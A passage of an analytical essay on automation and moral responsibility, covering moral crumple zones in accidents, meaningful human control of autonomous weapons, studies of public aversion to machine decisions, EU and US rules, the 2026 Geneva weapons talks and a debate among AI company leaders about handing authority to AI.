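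One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Other valves that should have been open had stayed closed since a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the amount of water from a different tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

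A headline in the Los Angeles Times two weeks later called the accident primarily "human error". The operators had made a terrible mistake. But the designers had built a control room that misled them, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to clear when the accident began.

In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, which made the plane stall. The angle then became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but whenever the pilots did it, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus knew about the icing problem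 and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

The pilots had enough information to save the plane, so some of the blame may have been fair. Elish is concerned with how much of it they received. For decades, American regulations have made the pilot "directly responsible" for an aircraft, while computers have taken over more and more of the flying.

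Elish does not claim that human operators always take the blame when an automated system fails. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and lawyers sued the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and investigators had months to find the cause before the story became widely known. Elish's examples are well-known accidents chosen to illustrate moral crumple zones, so they cannot show how common these are.

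In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was wheeling her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down. Within days the local police chief suggested that the driver, rather than Uber, might be at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

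An officer who quickly approves targets selected by a machine could easily end up in the same position. The army could say that a human made every decision, and if one of the targets turned out to be a school, it could blame the officer who approved it.

### Tracking and tracing

Many governments and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they disagree about what this requires. Heather Roff, who helped develop the idea, complains in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that people often take it to mean a finger on a button. Nobody has physical control over an arrow after releasing it, and insisting on a button could lead an army to choose an unguided mortar over a more accurate autonomous weapon. Roff thinks control consists of the processes and rules that people create to govern the use of force.

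*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions that such processes would have to meet.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If there are children at the target, the system must detect them and hold back, and it would have to act differently if the facts were different. The paper describes software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies and got good results, but it was detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs rather than tracking wolves.

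The tracing condition requires that we can trace what the system does to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person need not be in control at the final moment. Drunk drivers may be unable to steer properly when they crash, but we can trace the crash to their decision to drink before driving. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should likewise check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do. If the system's designers made this check impossible, we can trace responsibility to them.

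The aircraft failed the tracking condition because the soldiers' surrender did not stop it. Whether it met the tracing condition depends on who knew that this might happen. If the designers knew and kept quiet, the deaths trace back to them. If they told the general, who launched it anyway, the deaths trace back to the general. If nobody was in a position to know, the aircraft failed the tracing condition too, and the army should never have launched it.

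This is a better approach than looking for a culprit afterwards, because an army can use it to work out what to check before the first mission. But it does not specify how reliable the tracking has to be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that we may need to set a reasonable threshold, and that people can disagree about which moral reasons a system should track. They also accept that a system could meet their conditions while serving evil goals, although there would then at least be someone to blame.

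### Six buttons and a crash

A person who is supposed to be in control may not feel responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this with 274 people recruited online, who watched ten videos of flights by an autonomous delivery drone. In each video the drone got into trouble and handed control to the participant, who had seven seconds to pick one of six possible actions or reject them all.

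A simulated AI system greyed out actions it judged unsafe. Participants could choose from six, four, two or only one action, depending on their group. One of the available actions was correct in each of the first nine drone flights, but every action in the tenth led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

People with only one available action felt much less responsible than people with two, four or six (H = 98.87, p < 0.001), and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. H is a statistic for comparing how several groups rank on a scale. Dividing it by one less than the number of people (98.87/273) suggests that the groups explain roughly 36% of the variation in the rankings.

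The number of choices had no significant effect on how responsible people thought the developer was. The paper's abstract also reports no change in how responsible they thought the AI system was, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. By the same rough measure, the number of choices explains only about 4% of the variation in ratings of the AI system, so any effect was small.

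People with one available action also made better decisions in the first nine flights, as expected, since that action was the correct one. Cutting the choices from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy. The help therefore improved decisions only when it left people with nothing to choose between, which was also when they stopped feeling responsible. They could still have rejected the one remaining action, but across all groups people rejected all the available actions less than 2% of the time.

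Faas and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But the last flight was going to crash whatever anyone did, and people with six buttons still felt more responsible than people with one. This more worrying result suggests that a designer could create a willing moral crumple zone, a person who accepts blame for a system's failure, by adding buttons that can't prevent the failure. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

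Nobody was hurt in the experiment, few participants are likely to have flown a drone, and a single question measured their sense of responsibility. A soldier who had killed someone might feel responsible even with only one button to press, or might cling more firmly to the belief that there was no choice. But the experiment is good evidence that how responsible people feel can be a poor guide to how much control they had.

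### Deaths nobody answers for

Even if automated systems would cause fewer wrongful deaths than humans, as the comparative reply claims, that would not settle who should answer for the deaths that remain. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) also treats accountability for a system's actions as a separate question from how well the system behaves.

But it would be unfair to compare machines with an ideal army in which every wrongful killing ends in a fair trial. After 130 errors led to the shooting down of the two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the Air Force court-martialled only one officer, and he was acquitted. When so many people make small mistakes, perhaps nobody deserves much of the blame, even if no autonomous weapon is involved. In other cases somebody clearly deserves blame, but witnesses stay silent or prosecutors lose interest.

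These invented figures show why both the number of deaths and the share with a culprit matter:

| | Wrongful deaths | Someone answers for them | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, weak military courts | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Soldiers, strong military courts | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Machines | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Even if nobody is ever held responsible for what the machines do, they cause fewer deaths that no one answers for than an army that rarely investigates its soldiers. They cause more such deaths than an army with good courts, but they kill 50 fewer people in total.

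Sparrow could reply that the table equates two different things. When a court fails to convict a guilty soldier, someone still deserves punishment, and the victim's family can campaign to reopen the case. When a machine kills and nobody is at fault, the family has no case to reopen. That is a real loss, but it is hard to believe that it outweighs 50 lives, and most families would surely prefer their relative to be alive than to have someone to blame.

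The better reason to worry about the responsibility gap is that it could lead to more deaths. Commanders who know they will never answer for a weapon's mistakes have less reason to test it properly or to stop using it when it goes wrong, and the 50 deaths could become 150. An army can guard against this without proving that anyone deserves blame. After every wrongful strike, it can pay the families promptly, stop using the weapon until it understands what happened, and require a named officer to explain the strike.

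## What the public and governments will accept

A machine that outperformed every judge and soldier would still need permission to replace them. In a democracy, the government grants that permission, and it has to give some weight to what voters will tolerate. Psychologists have asked people about such machines for years, and the answers depend heavily on whether the machine would make the decision, advise a human or check a human's decision.

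### A child, a surgeon and a computer

In a hypothetical case, a child called Jason has been hit by a car and will probably be paralysed unless he has an operation that carries a 5% chance of killing him. The hospital cannot reach his parents. In one version a Dr Jones decides to operate, and in another a computer system called HealthComp does.

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies that used stories like this with people recruited online in the United States and Canada. In most, roughly 120 people read about a human decision-maker and another 120 or so read about a machine, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to decide.

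| | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Jason's operation, and he dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Jason's operation, and he recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The aversion persisted when Jason recovered. In another study, some people read that the drone strike had killed a terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. They preferred the human officer about as strongly as people who read that the strike had killed the children.

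But one good outcome does not show that a machine is reliable, and readers may have thought HealthComp was lucky. Success rates are a better test. When Bigman and Gray said that Dr Jones and HealthComp each succeeded 75% of the time, only 7% of people chose HealthComp. When they raised HealthComp's rate to 95%, 72% of people chose it.

Most people chose the automated system once they saw its failure rate next to the doctor's. The other 28% still wanted the doctor, even though the doctor would fail in 25 of every 100 cases and the system in 5.

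In a further version, each participant rated only the doctor or only the computer, and a 95% success rate did not make the computer significantly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray take this as a sign that the aversion is hard to overcome. But the higher rate did not improve the doctor's ratings either, so participants may have paid little attention to the numbers.

Participants thought the machines were worse than people at thinking and almost incapable of feeling, and these beliefs statistically explained much of the aversion. Yet giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it claim emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable. The studies predate today's chatbots, and people who talk to one every day might answer differently.

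### Advising and checking

Bigman and Gray also offered 100 people a third option for Jason's operation, in which Dr Jones would decide after hearing HealthComp's recommendation. Sixty-four people chose this option, 32 wanted Dr Jones to decide alone, and four wanted HealthComp to decide.

Acceptance also depends on the kind of advice. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), report four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants distrusted advisers who reasoned in a utilitarian way, by adding up harms and benefits, and they expected machines to reason like that. This finding is awkward for supporters of the comparative reply, which also relies on adding up harms.

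Machines may be more welcome as checkers that make sure others follow rules people have already agreed on. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on this. In the first, 259 people read about a shoe company with a financial incentive to cut corners. Either an executive or an AI system checked that its factories met ethical standards. People were slightly more inclined to buy the shoes if the AI did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). In a similar experiment about a bank, the difference was larger (5.24 against 4.21), and people suspected the AI less of ulterior motives.

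In the fifth experiment, 302 Americans rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing labour standards and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be.

People clearly minded the AI less as a checker, but they did not prefer it. With 153 people in the checking group and a standard deviation of 38.4, the standard error is 38.4/√153, or about 3.1, so the mean of 46.9 is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The earlier experiments may have made the AI look better by comparing it with an executive who stood to gain from ignoring problems. The AI's lead disappeared in the last experiment, which replaced the executive with a man called Everett.

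Nyilasy and colleagues think the AI does well because people believe it has nothing to gain. To test this, they told some participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put money ahead of ethics. If the explanation were right, the AI's lead should have shrunk, but it stayed at about 0.3 points. This weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because people still suspected the human more. The experiments were also about buying shoes, so the results may not hold for decisions such as jailing someone. No participant considered a checker like Arkin's ethical governor, which vetoes attacks that break the rules.

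### Judges with and without software

Surveys about courts give mixed results. A 2018 Pew survey, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), found that 56% of Americans thought it unacceptable to use automated risk scores for people up for parole, while 42% thought it acceptable. But *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, cites a survey in which 54% of people expected AI to make fairer decisions than humans and 33% expected the reverse. Perhaps people think of biased officials when asked about fairness in general, but when asked about parole they imagine a prisoner having to plead his case to a computer.

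Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments and found that people generally saw a machine judge as less fair than a human one. Giving people a hearing narrowed this gap, as did making the machine's decision easier to understand. In some circumstances, people thought the machine judge was no less fair than the human one.

A much larger study found an easier way to close the gap. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who saw the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Giving a human the final say over the algorithm eliminated the gap, even when that person barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly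 among some others.

A court could make an automated decision look fair by having an official glance at it and sign, even if the official never caught a mistake. That would be convenient for courts, but it should worry defendants, who might lose the benefit of a careful judge without the public noticing.

### Autonomous weapons and the public conscience

openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* describes an American survey in which 55% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and nearly 40% of all respondents were strongly opposed. Opposition was especially common among well-informed people and members of the military. Fifty-three percent supported a campaign to ban the weapons.

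The political scientist Michael Horowitz then tested whether these attitudes depended on context. In a reply to Charli Carpenter, who had carried out the earlier survey, Horowitz says that support rose when the survey presented the weapons as more necessary (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience*, published on the same international relations blog (2016), argues that Horowitz encouraged people to think about benefits and disregard morality. This would mean that Horowitz measured when people will set their moral concerns aside rather than what those concerns are.

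Carpenter is right that a question mentioning only benefits is slanted. But a question with no context isn't neutral either, because people fill in the context themselves, perhaps from films. And a government deciding whether to buy a weapon will have to consider what the weapon is for. Horowitz's result is decent evidence that many people's opposition is not absolute, but it isn't evidence that they lack a moral objection.

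How a survey describes the enemy also matters. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a survey experiment in several countries, points out that most earlier experiments used American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists. This may have inflated approval, since few people feel much sympathy for a terrorist. The harder cases involve conscripts, or a child goatherd who may be a scout.

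These polls could matter to lawyers because of the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. The version in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions says that in cases no treaty covers, civilians and combatants keep the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". *How to Engage the Public* (2015) argues that the clause gives ordinary people a say in what is permissible in war, especially over new technology, but warns that many polls on military drones are open to bias.

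Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only helps them interpret other rules. The International Court of Justice cited it in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but did not conclude that every use of them would be unlawful. It is also unclear whether a view held by 55% of people in one country amounts to a dictate of public conscience. "Conscience" suggests a view that people hold after reflection, and people answering an online survey may never have thought about the subject before.

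### Truth, prejudice or legitimacy

People may be averse to machines making these decisions because they correctly see that HealthComp does not care whether Jason lives, and think that whoever decides should care. The jump from 7% to 72% fits this explanation well, because people would answer this way if they thought a machine's decision was wrong in itself but that saving enough extra lives could outweigh the wrong.

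People would also give these answers if they simply distrusted machines until someone showed them a good record. A study could test this explanation by asking about decisions with no moral side, such as where to drill for water. If people were equally averse to machines there, the aversion would have little to do with morality. Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they did not test this.

Wide agreement on its own is weak evidence that a view is right. In 1958 only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. That disapproval was prejudice, and aversion to machines could be too. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) found that people reject algorithms more often when mistakes would have more serious consequences. When the algorithm is more reliable than a person, this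 makes them less likely to succeed in the cases that matter most. That is a mistake unless it also matters who decides. In that case they may have a reason, but it would have to be a very good one to justify 20 more failures in every 100 operations.

Courts have to take public aversion to machine judges seriously even if it is mistaken. People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so a court that most people regard as illegitimate may find its rulings harder to enforce. But this argument would weaken as people got used to machine judges. It also concerns only whether people accept a court, not whether the court deserves acceptance, and people seem to accept a machine's decision if a human signs it, even without checking it carefully.

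The argument from legitimacy is even weaker in war, because an army does not need the consent of the people it attacks, and these surveys mostly ask people in rich countries who are unlikely to face the weapons. If public conscience is to limit what armies do, researchers should also survey people who live where these weapons are used.

### European and American rules

European law gives people some protection from decisions made by software alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from leaving a decision entirely to software if it has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are when a contract requires automation, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human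 intervene. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

The obvious way round Article 22 is to have someone sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include software that helps judges apply the law and software that triages emergency patients. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as these.

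The AI Act does not cover military systems. The main American policy on those is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, and it permits autonomous weapons if they pass testing and, in most cases, a review by senior officials. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the mission, so the directive allows arrangements ranging from a gunner selecting every target to an officer choosing only the area and time of an attack.

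### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus. At the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they again failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the legal news service Jurist, they instead asked a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after it is drafted whether it should be binding.

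The United States wanted voluntary norms for autonomous weapons rather than treaty prohibitions. Russia argued that the law of armed conflict already governs these weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters of a binding treaty, most of whom think existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a treaty. The Red Cross also wants binding rules, to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

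Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a critical account of how the text changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on the final day, the draft no longer called the instrument binding, but it still proposed to "negotiate" one "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", and given the consensus rule, it may have been the most he could get.

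Russia's position is partly right, because the duties of distinction and proportionality already apply to anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. But those duties leave open how much of the judgement a person must make, and the treaty's supporters want to settle that. Most of them would not be satisfied even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to pursue legal rules elsewhere. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind the armies most likely to use them, but it might make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

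### Governing society and completing a task

The people building the most capable AI systems also disagree about how much authority to give them. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will and often should hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compare this to driving, which they say people should do much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer. This extends the comparative reply to systems far more capable than any court or army now uses.

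Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

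Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that he opposes letting AI govern society but distinguishes this from letting it complete a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks the second is often desirable and will save lives, but that some uses may need to slow down or stop. Axios stood by its report.

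He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He has a point, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, but the criticism also applies to Anthropic's products.

Amodei's distinction explains how someone can accept the comparative reply for cars and reject it for parliaments. People still choose where a better driver takes them, but a better ruler would make their choices for them. He wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...".

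The distinction between a task and an exercise of power is less help with bail, triage and targeting, because each is both, and the person affected did not ask for it. Deciding one bail hearing looks like a task, but software that decided every hearing in a country would in effect set the country's policy on detention before trial. A legislature could keep that choice by setting the cut-off openly and letting the machine apply it, as long as the legislature could also see when the results were unjust and change them.
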